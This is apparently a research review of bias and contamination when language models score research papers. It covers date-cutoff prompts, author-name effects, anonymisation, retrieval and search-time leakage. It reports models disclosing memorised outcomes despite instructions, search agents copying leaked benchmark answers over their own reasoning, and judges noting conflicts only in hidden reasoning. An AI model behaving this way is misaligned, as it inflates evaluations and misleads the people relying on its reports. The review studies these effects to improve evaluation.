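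The remaining gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus found them only slightly harder, with Brier scores of 0.243 on the later questions and 0.232 on the earlier ones, a difference of about 15% of the remaining gap. But these scores don't rule out a larger difference for the model, because people made their forecasts soon after each question opened, whereas a model that obeyed the instruction had to forecast everything from January 2023. It would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones.

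Another comparison avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, like the earlier two-judge design. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which has a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so better forecasting doesn't explain its lead. After adjusting for that difference, the benefit of later knowledge is about 0.09. DeepSeek may have used news from shortly before each answer rather than the answer itself, but the instruction ruled out both.

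### Later knowledge that the question doesn't mention

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested which kinds of knowledge an instruction can suppress in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, using two versions of the instruction.

| Test | Example | Questions | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 675 | 82.5% |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 303 | 70.0% |
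| Counterfactual | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff in 2018? | 689 | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because a model whose knowledge ended in 2018 wouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed the games to 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, but the models usually gave the real date. The result for word meanings is weaker than it looks, because a definition counted as a success if it moved any distance towards the older meaning. Random changes in wording could therefore succeed about half the time.

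Judging a paper's significance resembles the counterfactual test. Suppose an evaluator asks a judge how significant a 2012 paper on CRISPR gene editing is, using only what researchers knew in 2012. The question doesn't mention the Nobel Prize or the treatments that followed, but the judge could still give the paper a top score because of them, even if it leaves them out of its written assessment.

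Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning models had larger gaps, but differences between the tasks may explain it. A model can get the Olympics question right with one deliberate step, by noting that the games take place every four years. Estimating a probability involves no such step, and memory can shift the estimate slightly without appearing in the reasoning. Scoring a document out of 4 or 100 is more like estimating a probability.

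The counterfactual test also can't distinguish a model that ignores what happened from one that deliberately avoids the truth, because each question had two options and the model succeeded by switching away from the answer it would normally give. This matters for judges because a judge with no memory of a good paper's acceptance would still often say "accept". A judge that responded to an instruction by marking down every paper it recognised would pass this kind of test but be unfair to those papers.

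### From forecasts to document scores

The forecasting results probably apply best to inflated validation. A conference decision, like a forecasting question, has two possible outcomes, and the model may remember which one occurred. In the worked example near the start, memory raised a judge's measured accuracy from 62% to 72%. An instruction that removed half of that inflation would lower the measured accuracy to 67%, and the evaluator couldn't tell from this figure how much inflation remained.

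How much of the bias the instruction removes probably depends on how famous the paper is. Most papers get little coverage, so they may be more like the business questions, where the instruction closed nearly all of the gap. Famous papers are more like the election questions. This is a problem for an evaluator, because the instruction would work worst on the papers whose outcomes a judge is most likely to know.

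The results apply less well to score bias. An instruction about dates gives the judge no reason to discount familiar wording, and it allows the judge to use information about the authors from before the date. If a laboratory was already famous in 2015, a judge can favour its 2016 paper and still follow the instruction.

### Better wording and recall-based prompts

The wording and position of the instruction affect how well it works. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared implicit instructions, such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009", with explicit ones, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". Models leaked less information from after the stated date when the instruction was explicit, and when it came before the question rather than after it.

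Current models still revealed many outcomes. GPT-5.4 gave the real outcome 50% of the time when the date limit was one day before the event, 13% when it was 14 days before, and 7% when it was 30 days before. Ding and colleagues count every correct answer as a leak, but many of GPT-5.4's correct answers may be ordinary forecasts, since people can often predict an event the day before it happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers look more like memory, because its rate stayed between 41% and 44% at all three date limits.

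Ding and colleagues argue that a prompt can't teach a model to check each fact against a date, so they trained models to do this. Qwen2.5 7B learned from example answers with critiques that identified any information from after the cutoff, and its average leakage fell from 77% to under 1%. Because correct predictions count as leaks, a rate that low could mean the model also stopped making reasonable forecasts. A judge trained this way might become reluctant to call any paper promising.

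In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only prompting, but had the model write something before it answered. In self-recall, the model states its cutoff in one short sentence. In question-recall, it gives a short overview of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The model's own statement is meant to keep it focused on the cutoff and steer it towards earlier knowledge. The table shows how often each prompt produced the correct answer on counterfactual questions.

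| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 51% | 39% | 62% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 25% | 33% | 61% |
| With self-recall | 65% | 53% | 68% |
| With question-recall | 55% | 44% | 69% |
| With self-recall, then question-recall | 66% | 59% | 70% |

Self-recall followed by question-recall helped all three models, but they still failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads the model to retrieve later facts related to the question, whereas one short sentence is too brief for this to happen.

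These success rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers keep. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o reached 57% here and 14% in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* on the looser measure, which counts any changed answer. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff instruction.

They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Average success rose from 72% with the basic instruction to 90% with both kinds of recall. But the correct answer was always "no" when a cutoff applied, so a prompt that just made the model say "no" more often would also have raised the score.

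Question-recall could help a judge by giving it earlier work to compare the paper with, but it could also lead the judge to recall later work and misdate that work. An evaluator can check the years in the overview, but not whether the score depends on something the overview omits.

### How author details change scores

Hiding identity is worthwhile only if identity affects scores. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested this in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, using four models and abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. The models scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including clarity, grammar and originality, then scored it again in a new session with different information about the author.

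For 500 abstracts, the added information was an invented CV for the first author, either impressive or weak. For another 1,000, it was the name of a famous researcher in the field, presented as the first author. All the abstracts were newer than the models' training data, so any effect of a famous name came from what the models had learned about the person, not from having seen the paper in training.

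Weak CVs had the most consistent effect, which was to lower scores. Famous names raised scores in many cases, and impressive CVs had the smallest effect. Larger models were generally more affected. Weak CVs lowered scores most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral 8×7B, and caused no significant overall drop for the smallest model, Llama 3 8B. But impressive CVs had no significant effect on either of those two larger models.

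Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more affected because they have learned more about authors and institutions. That would fit the results for famous names, but it fits the invented CVs less well, because a CV supplies most of the relevant information itself. Larger models may instead respond more to everything in the prompt. The evidence for an effect of size is also weak, because it comes from four models in three families.

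The comparison with famous names lacks a control. The original prompt in that experiment contained no author, so some of the change could come from adding any name. In the detailed results, the researchers looked for increases mainly among the lowest-scoring 10% of abstracts and for decreases mainly among the highest-scoring 10%, because many abstracts already had top marks. But unusually low scores tend to rise after any change to the prompt, and unusually high ones tend to fall. A second set of prompts with unknown names and average CVs would show how much of the change came from this.

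*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), by contrast, concluded that there was no affiliation bias. Five open models read 200 papers on organ transplantation and predicted which quarter of the field's journal ranking each paper's journal fell in. Each model judged every paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one (the US National Institutes of Health) and with a less prestigious one (the Walter Reed Army Institute). The differences were not statistically significant for any model.

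The data are also consistent with a small bias. All five models put slightly more papers in the top half of the ranking with the prestigious affiliation than with the less prestigious one. Across the models, the totals were 536 of 1,000 judgements with the prestigious affiliation and 515 of 1,000 with the other, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, which the transplantation study cites, found a similar difference of 1.7 points in acceptance rates. With 200 papers per condition, a simple comparison for one model would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 14 points or larger.

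The models also chose the right quarter only 25% to 35% of the time, when guessing would be right 25% of the time. They put most papers in the middle two quarters, so an affiliation had little chance to change the result. This study is therefore weak evidence against the bias that Howell and colleagues found when they changed the institution on manuscripts.

### Removing names, titles and wording

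Anonymising a paper takes more than removing the authors' names. The affiliations, acknowledgements, journal header and links to code can also identify it, as can phrases such as "in our earlier work" followed by a citation. A model can recall a paper's outcome most easily from the title, so an evaluator may want to remove that too.

*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a procedure for data that contains names:

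1. Find every kind of name the model may know more about in some cases than in others, such as authors, companies or genes.
2. Replace each name with a code, using the same code wherever it appears.
3. Look for other details that reveal the name. In colorectal cancer, for example, a mutation frequency of 42% points to the gene KRAS.
4. Shuffle the entries and give them to the model in a new session.
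5. Give the original version to the same model in another session, and compare the results.

For a paper, the details in step 3 could include an unusual sample size, the name of a new method or the score on a well-known benchmark.

Another option is to swap names between documents, as *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes. The text still reads naturally, but swapping authors' names would work badly because each paper would gain or lose from the reputation of whoever's name it received.

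Paraphrasing removes clues in the wording. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares masking alone with masking followed by paraphrasing, using transcripts of companies' earnings calls. In the second method, GPT-4o-mini masks the names, and a separate check tests whether the company and date can still be identified. If they can, the model paraphrases the text and the check runs again, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of transcripts after masking alone and in 9% after the second method.

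Paraphrasing also breaks up familiar wording, so it is the only prompt-based remedy that directly addresses the effect of predictability on scores. But models tend to write predictable text, which several judges prefer. If a model paraphrases only the papers that fail an identification check, those papers may gain an advantage. An evaluator should therefore paraphrase every paper or none, and shouldn't use the judge to do it. Paraphrasing also prevents the judge from assessing the quality of the original writing.

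### Identifying authors from an anonymous abstract

Even with the names removed, a paper's ideas can help identify its author, because researchers tend to return to the same problems. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* tested whether models could do this by giving them a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors to rank, one of them real and the other four experts on similar subjects. Qwen2.5 72B ranked the real author first 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B about 40%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

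Twenty graduate researchers did the same task and were right only 11% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so their score probably reflects how they spread their confidence more than what they knew. The comparison with 20% is more informative.

The models hadn't been trained on these papers, so they must have linked the subject or approach to what they knew about the researchers. Fame didn't seem to matter much. The models' shortlists of likely authors, which averaged about two names, included the real author 54% of the time when that was the paper's most published author and 52% when it was the least published. But the models had only five names to choose from, which made the task easier than identifying an author without a list. A judge gets no such list and may never try to guess who the author is.

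A paper from the training data should be easier to identify, because the judge may recognise the work itself. In the recall probes described earlier, GPT-5.5 seemed to recognise some papers from a single sentence. In economics, *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could reconstruct masked names and dates from very little context.

### What anonymising costs

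*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) reported an early success for anonymisation. GPT-3.5 judged whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, and the researchers simulated trades based on its answers. In the anonymised version, they replaced company names with "Blahblahblah" and also replaced the names of well-known products, since a headline about a new iPhone is clearly about Apple.

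During the training period, trading on anonymised headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, because the model might remember what happened to the shares. The average daily return was 0.31% with anonymised headlines against 0.25% with the originals in one set, and 0.14% against 0.11% in another, though only the second difference was statistically significant. They concluded that general knowledge about a company distracted the model from the headline, and that this outweighed the benefit of memory. If the same happens with papers, hiding a famous author's name could make a model's scores more accurate as well as fairer.

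Later evidence points the other way. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from 2,488 transcripts dated after its training ended, so memory couldn't help it with the original or anonymised text. When the model's estimate from the original text was one standard deviation higher, the company was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The figure was 4.7 points after masking and 4.9 after the more thorough method. Estimates from the anonymised text didn't improve predictions that already used the estimate from the original.

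Knowing who the text was about had helped the model interpret it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may show discipline at a profitable technology company. With the name and number masked, the two announcements look the same. When the researchers restored one type of detail at a time, numbers and the names of companies and people recovered the most of what masking had lost.

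Research papers depend on such details too. A trial with 40 patients and one with 4,000 support very different conclusions, and a reader can't judge whether a method beats the best alternative if both names are missing. An evaluator should therefore keep numbers, methods and comparisons wherever possible, even though they make the paper easier to recognise. Removing authors' names and affiliations loses less, because the quality of a paper's argument doesn't depend on them. They can give some indication of whether the work is reliable, but a judge that uses them will also penalise good work by unknown researchers.

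The cost also makes it hard to measure bias by comparing original and anonymised scores. If a judge becomes less accurate when it can't identify the papers, the cause may be lost memory or lost evidence. Papers that the judge can't have seen provide a way to separate them:

effect of memory = drop in accuracy on seen papers − drop in accuracy on unseen papers

In a hypothetical example, anonymising papers lowers a judge's accuracy from 72% to 63% on papers from its training data and from 62% to 58% on newer ones. The judge has no memory of the newer papers, so their four-point drop comes from lost evidence. If anonymising removes as much useful evidence from the older papers, four points of their nine-point drop also come from lost evidence, and the other five come from memory. The true effect of memory is larger than five points if the judge still recognises some of the older papers.

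### A sample prompt

The following prompt combines an explicit date at the start, both kinds of recall and a paper without author details:

> Use only information available before 1 October 2024. Ignore anything you know about what happened to this paper later, including decisions, citations, prizes, replications and retractions. I have removed the authors, institutions and venue. Do not try to identify them. State the date limit in one sentence. In a second sentence, name the most relevant earlier work and the year it appeared. Then score the paper from 1 to 4 for originality, significance and rigour, and quote the passage that best supports each score.

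The date should be the paper's submission date. The quotations make the judge point to evidence in the text, and the evaluator can check that the quoted passages exist. But they don't prove that this evidence determined the score, just as an explanation with no sign of later knowledge didn't prove that the forecast was free of it.

None of the experiments above tested this prompt, or any date instruction, on the scores of research papers. Their results suggest the prompt should make the judge less likely to repeat a known outcome and should prevent the simplest kinds of bias towards named authors. But it can't make an old set of conference decisions safe for validation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that when a model has seen the outcomes, a correct answer could come from either skill or memory, whatever the prompt.

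An evaluator can at least check for side effects by running the prompt on papers too new to be in the judge's training data. The instruction to ignore later events should barely change their scores, because the training data contains no later events to ignore. If the scores fall, the instruction has made the judge harsher in general, and a similar fall among older papers doesn't show that the judge has stopped using its memory. With new papers, the problem may instead be that the judge lacks recent literature it needs to score them.

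## Giving the model current literature, and the limits in fast-moving fields

A judge model can't detect that a paper's idea is old if the earlier work came out after the model's training ended. Retrieval augmentation can add the missing papers to the prompt, but the model may still have memorized the submission or its outcome during training. The search may also retrieve an outcome that wasn't in the model's training data.

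### How retrieval-based scoring works

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that looks for earlier work that undermines a paper's claims to be new. They illustrate it with a paper on training AI agents to make long series of decisions:

1. **Form queries.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identifies the paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, and writes three differently worded queries for each. The example paper produced 12 queries.
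2. **Search.** An academic search engine returned 2,328 results.
3. **Select.** The system keeps the results that the search engine rates as fully relevant. It removes duplicates, the paper itself and anything published later, then takes up to 50 papers on the task and 10 on each contribution. In the example, 73 remained.
4. **Compare.** The model reads the paper alongside each earlier paper found for its contributions, one at a time, and decides whether the earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty. To say that it does, the model must quote both papers.
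5. **Check.** A program looks for the quotations in the two texts. If it can't find them, the system withdraws the refutation.

OpenNovelty produces a report, not a score. To get a score, an evaluator would add the comparisons to the judge's prompt, along with the marking instructions.

The system withdraws doubtful refutations because Zhang and colleagues consider a false accusation worse for authors than a missed overlap. Its mistakes will therefore tend to make papers look more original than they are. A gap in the collection has the same effect. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that any assessment depends on what the collection covers. Zhang and colleagues have published reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions but have not yet compared the system's conclusions with those of experts.

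They also say the system does not rely on what the model learned in training. That is true of the earlier papers, which all come from the search. But the same model writes the queries and judges the overlap, and its training may already have biased it for or against the paper being judged.

### Tests on research papers

The transplantation study that found little effect of affiliation also tested retrieval. Llama 3.3 sorted 80 papers into four groups by journal rank, using several kinds of prompt and four randomness settings. At the best setting, it put 28 papers in the right group with retrieval and 26 with a zero-shot prompt. Averaged over the four settings, its accuracy was 32% with retrieval and 30% without.

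*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* concludes that retrieval was the best strategy, but the difference was only two papers, which could easily be chance. The study built a separate index from each paper, so the search returned passages from the paper under review and not from related work. The other prompts contained only the abstract. The test therefore compared parts of the full text with the abstract and did not measure the value of current literature.

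Jiang and Ng, in *Tech Overview*, describe the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which searches arXiv for related work, including papers on the same problem, papers with similar techniques and relevant benchmarks. It summarises the most useful ones, writes a review and scores the submission on seven qualities, including originality. Jiang and Ng used 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 to find the best way of combining the seven scores, then tested the result on 147 others. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, about the same as the 0.41 between two human reviewers. With 147 papers, the 95% interval for the 0.42 runs from about 0.28 to 0.54.

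Jiang and Ng don't report a run without search, so we can't tell how much the search contributed. They also don't name the language model or mention removing the submission's own arXiv page from the search results. An accepted paper's arXiv copy often has "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2025" at the top of each page. Some of the decisions could therefore have come from the model's training data or from the search. Repeating the test without search, and on submissions without public decisions, would help distinguish these explanations from good judgement.

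A judge may misjudge novelty even when it has the right papers. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) introduce RQ-Bench, a benchmark of 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. They gave models the earlier papers behind each question and asked for five new questions. Two judges, instructed not to use outside knowledge, then scored the models' questions and the reconstructed question against those earlier papers. Giving the judges these papers resembles retrieval with a perfect search.

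For 50 cases, two human experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions. The table shows which each evaluator found less obvious.

| Evaluator | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The judges' figures exaggerate any preference for GPT-5.5, because it had five questions in each comparison and the authors had only one. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would rank one of GPT-5.5's first 83% of the time. But the experts' results suggest that the judges' top choices weren't especially original. Gemini is unlikely to have marked down the authors' questions because it remembered them. Its training cutoff is January 2025 and the benchmark's papers date from that month onwards, so it can't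 have seen many of the questions before.

The experts found many of the generated questions too narrow and too closely tied to one earlier paper. The judges could detect this when asked directly, and rated the authors' question as less tied to its source in 82% and 90% of cases. But they didn't count narrowness against a question when judging its novelty, so an evaluator could ask about narrowness separately.

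Treating questions as more novel when they are less similar to the retrieved papers would not have solved the problem. The authors' questions were slightly more similar to the earlier papers than GPT-5.5's were, so this method would have favoured GPT-5.5's questions, which the experts liked less.

### When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

If a recent paper was not in the judge's training data, the retrieved text supplies information the judge lacked. A conflict arises when the judge learned that the best accuracy on a test is 80% but a retrieved paper reports 90%, or that a finding is well established but the search returns a failed replication.

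Studies disagree about whether models answer factual questions from the prompt or from what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the quality and amount of text in the prompt. In one earlier study, researchers changed a name in a passage, and models kept the answer they had learned 47% of the time. In another, models followed fluent passages that contradicted what they had learned 96% of the time. In a third, models given 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. A model judge that sees one new abstract may therefore keep its old view of a field, but several papers that agree would probably change that view.

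Following the retrieved text can also be a mistake. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. A preprint with exaggerated claims could mislead a judge in the same way, and much of the recent literature in a new field is unreviewed preprints.

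The judge's written assessment may not mention the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models kept their learned answers most often. Across the models tested, the most common failure was following the conflicting document without mentioning a conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted conflicts in their reasoning more often than in the explanation they gave the user. An evaluator who can see the reasoning should check it as well as the final assessment.

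*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least persuasive on facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicted a model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Such facts include the best result on a benchmark and the most recent work on a problem.

These experiments mostly test question answering. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) is closer to scoring documents, because it studies how models fail at marking answers when the reference answer they are given conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give. Marking an answer is still simpler than scoring originality, which has no reference answer to compare against.

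To test whether a judge uses the literature it is given, an evaluator can invent an abstract with the same main idea as the submission and an earlier date, then add it to the search results. The originality score should fall sharply with this abstract but change little with an unrelated invented one, which serves as a control. If the score barely moves in either case, the judge isn't using the literature.

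A judge that passes this test may still favour famous authors. Search results can contradict a particular fact, but they are unlikely to contradict a general impression that a laboratory does good work.

### How a search can reveal the outcome

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity on public tests of AI models. The agents sometimes retrieved copies of the tests, with answers, from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. They did so for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the test and gave that instead.

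Questions whose answers are easy to find might also be easy to answer, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (3.4% of questions × 15 points).

The risk grows as tests get older and more websites copy them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, an older set, their main agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found an answer, it was right 98% of the time on MedMCQA and 96% on MedQA, but only 73% on the harder MedXpertQA. In a separate check of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60.

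Research papers may be more prone than exam questions to leaks through search. The system writes its queries to find text that resembles the paper, and the paper's own web pages are likely to match closely. For an ICLR submission, these include the OpenReview page, which shows the scores and decision. Academic databases often show a paper's journal and citation count beside its abstract.

The earlier formula for inflated validation also applies here if *r* is the share of papers whose outcomes the search reveals and the judge uses. Suppose *r* is 0.60, the outcomes the judge uses are right 95% of the time, and its accuracy on the other papers is 62%. Its measured accuracy will be 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.62, or about 82%. On new submissions, which have no decision to find, its accuracy will fall to 62%.

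Search can also bias scores. Suppose two equally good papers appeared after the judge's training ended, one a year ago and the other last week. A search may find praise, news coverage and citations for the first and nothing for the second. The older paper then has an advantage, even though neither was in the judge's training data.

### Blocked sources and date limits

Blocking websites works only for sources the evaluator thinks of. An evaluator could block OpenReview and conference websites, but the decision on a paper might also appear on an author's home page or in a later paper's reference list. OpenNovelty removes the submission by matching its identifier, web address or title. This could miss a preprint with a different title or a blog post about the paper.

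A date limit covers more sources, but it depends on accurate page dates and may let through pages with no recorded date. Han and colleagues restricted Perplexity's search to pages from before each test's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages had helped, though the limit may have removed legitimate evidence as well as answers.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked how well date limits work for forecasting questions whose answers are now known.

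| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 393 | 389 |
| At least one page contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| At least one page directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

These leaks greatly improved the forecasts' scores. The Brier score was 0.24 with documents free of later information, which is barely better than always answering 50%, and improved to 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it.

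The study identifies four causes, each of which could affect papers. Someone may update an old page, as when a laboratory adds a prize to a project page from 2022. A page may show links to newer stories beside the original text. The absence of any report can suggest that an event never happened. The recorded date may also be wrong.

The order of search results can reveal later events even when every page predates the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, that prominently showed articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with that conflict only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" showed no such pattern.

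Ranking papers by citations has the same effect. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. One part of its search takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword, and the system also uses citation counts when choosing the final passages. In *From months to days*, the United Nations University describes its review system, which also ranks related papers by citation count. If such a system assesses a 2018 paper today, it will tend to retrieve the 2017 papers that became influential, including some that hardly anyone had noticed in 2018.

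*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* recommends searching saved copies of the web with reliable dates. For papers, an evaluator could save the collection on the submission date, including the citation counts, or leave citations out of the ranking as OpenNovelty does. Saving the collection is easy for future conferences, but for past ones the evaluator would have to reconstruct it from dated records such as arXiv's version histories.

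### How much of a fast-moving field the judge has not seen

If a field's total literature grows by a fraction *g* each year, and the judge's training data ended *t* years ago, then

unseen share = 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*t*)

Suppose the literature doubles every year and the cutoff was nine months ago, so *g* = 1 and *t* = 0.75. The literature is now 2^0.75, or 1.68, times as large as it was at the cutoff. Papers from before the cutoff make up 1/1.68 of it, or 59%, and the other 41% are too new to be in the judge's training data. In a field that grows by 10% a year, the share that is too new is about 7%.

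For comparison, ICLR (2024) reported that its submissions grew by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. A conference can grow faster than its field, so the middle row of the table is only an illustration.

| Growth per year | Cutoff 3 months ago | Cutoff 9 months ago | Cutoff 18 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 61% | 11% | 30% | 51% |
| 100% | 16% | 41% | 65% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the training data contained every paper published before the cutoff. They also give old and new papers equal weight, although new work usually competes with recent work. If only papers from the past two years count, a judge with a nine-month-old cutoff lacks 54% of the literature in a field that doubles yearly and 40% in one that grows by 10% a year. Slow growth therefore limits the problem only in fields where old papers still matter.

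A judge without access to recent papers can score a repeated idea as if it were original. Suppose one submission contains a new idea and deserves 3.5 out of 4 for originality, while another repeats an idea from six months ago and deserves 2. Without the earlier paper, the judge may give both 3.5. It can also give a new paper too low a score because the problem or the methods used for comparison are unfamiliar. If the judge tends to give predictable text higher scores, unfamiliar terms could lower the paper's score further.

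Retrieval reduces the first effect. If the earlier paper is equally likely to be any paper in the literature, then in the field that doubles yearly there is a 41% chance that it is missing from the judge's training data. A search that finds 80% of the missing papers lowers the chance of overlooking the earlier paper to 8% (0.41 × 0.20).

That calculation assumes an up-to-date index. An index three months behind lacks the newest 16% of the literature. The search can find 80% of the other 25%, which leaves 5%, so the total chance of overlooking the earlier paper is about 21%, more than double the chance with an up-to-date index.

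The search may also work less well on new topics. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether search agents find new information or just confirm what they already know, using only facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind. People needed about the same time for both tests and solved a similar number of questions, so the new questions don't seem harder. An evaluator who tests a search system on papers the model remembers may therefore overestimate how well it will work on new ones.

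### What a search cannot supply

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenNovelty can't find papers missing from its search engine, such as very recent preprints, non-English papers and work in specialised repositories. Jiang and Ng expect their reviewer to be less accurate in fields where researchers don't publish freely on arXiv.

A system may lack a paper's full text even when its index lists the paper. *OpenScholar* searches the web for papers and adds the full text of those that are open access, but only the abstracts of the rest, which may leave out the detail that shows two methods are the same. An old index also misses recent papers. Asai, He and their colleagues released a collection that ran to October 2024, but tested the system with an earlier version that ended in January 2023.

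In some fields, new ideas appear first in talks, code repositories, company blog posts or private drafts. A general web search finds some of these, but it also makes the leaks described above possible. Papers under confidential review are unavailable until published, so neither a judge nor most human reviewers can detect that two groups have submitted the same idea.

A search can find a new paper, but other researchers may not yet have tried to replicate its results, used its method or pointed out its errors. In that case, the judge must assess the paper's importance from the text alone, which GPT-4o seemed to do poorly in Lu and colleagues' finance study. If the judge scores older papers in the same batch, it can use how other researchers responded to them, which makes the comparison unfair to the new one.

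### New models, new indexes and human judges

Replacing the judge with a newer model gives the judge more recent general knowledge. In a field whose literature doubles every year, moving from an 18-month-old cutoff to a three-month-old one reduces the share of papers published after the cutoff from 65% to 16%. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because a model's knowledge of the last months before its cutoff can be patchy. The evaluator also needs a new test set and can't assume that the new model's scores are comparable with the old one's.

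Updating the index takes much less compute than retraining the model, so an evaluator can do it every day. But the model still has outdated knowledge of the field from its training, which the search results have to correct. Frequent updates can also make scoring unfair, because a submission scored on Friday is compared with more literature than one scored on Monday and may look less original. The evaluator should score all competing papers against the same saved copy of the index.

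Human experts may know about recent talks, drafts and failed attempts that aren't in any index. But they disagree with each other. The two experts in the RQ-Bench comparison gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, and two ICLR reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.41. There are also too few of them to read everything in a field that doubles yearly, so an evaluator may want to save them for the papers that a model is least able to judge.

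The evaluator can find those papers by checking the dates in their reference lists. If 18 of a paper's 40 references are newer than the judge's cutoff, the judge wasn't trained on 45% of the work the authors considered relevant. The evaluator could send every paper above some threshold to human reviewers. But authors who repeat a recent idea may not cite it, so the evaluator should also check how many of the papers found by the search are newer than the cutoff.

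Dividing the work this way creates a problem when all the papers compete for the same places. If the human experts are stricter than the model, papers on the newest topics will get lower scores because of who judged them. To measure that difference, the experts should also score a random sample of the model's papers, and the model should score a sample of theirs.
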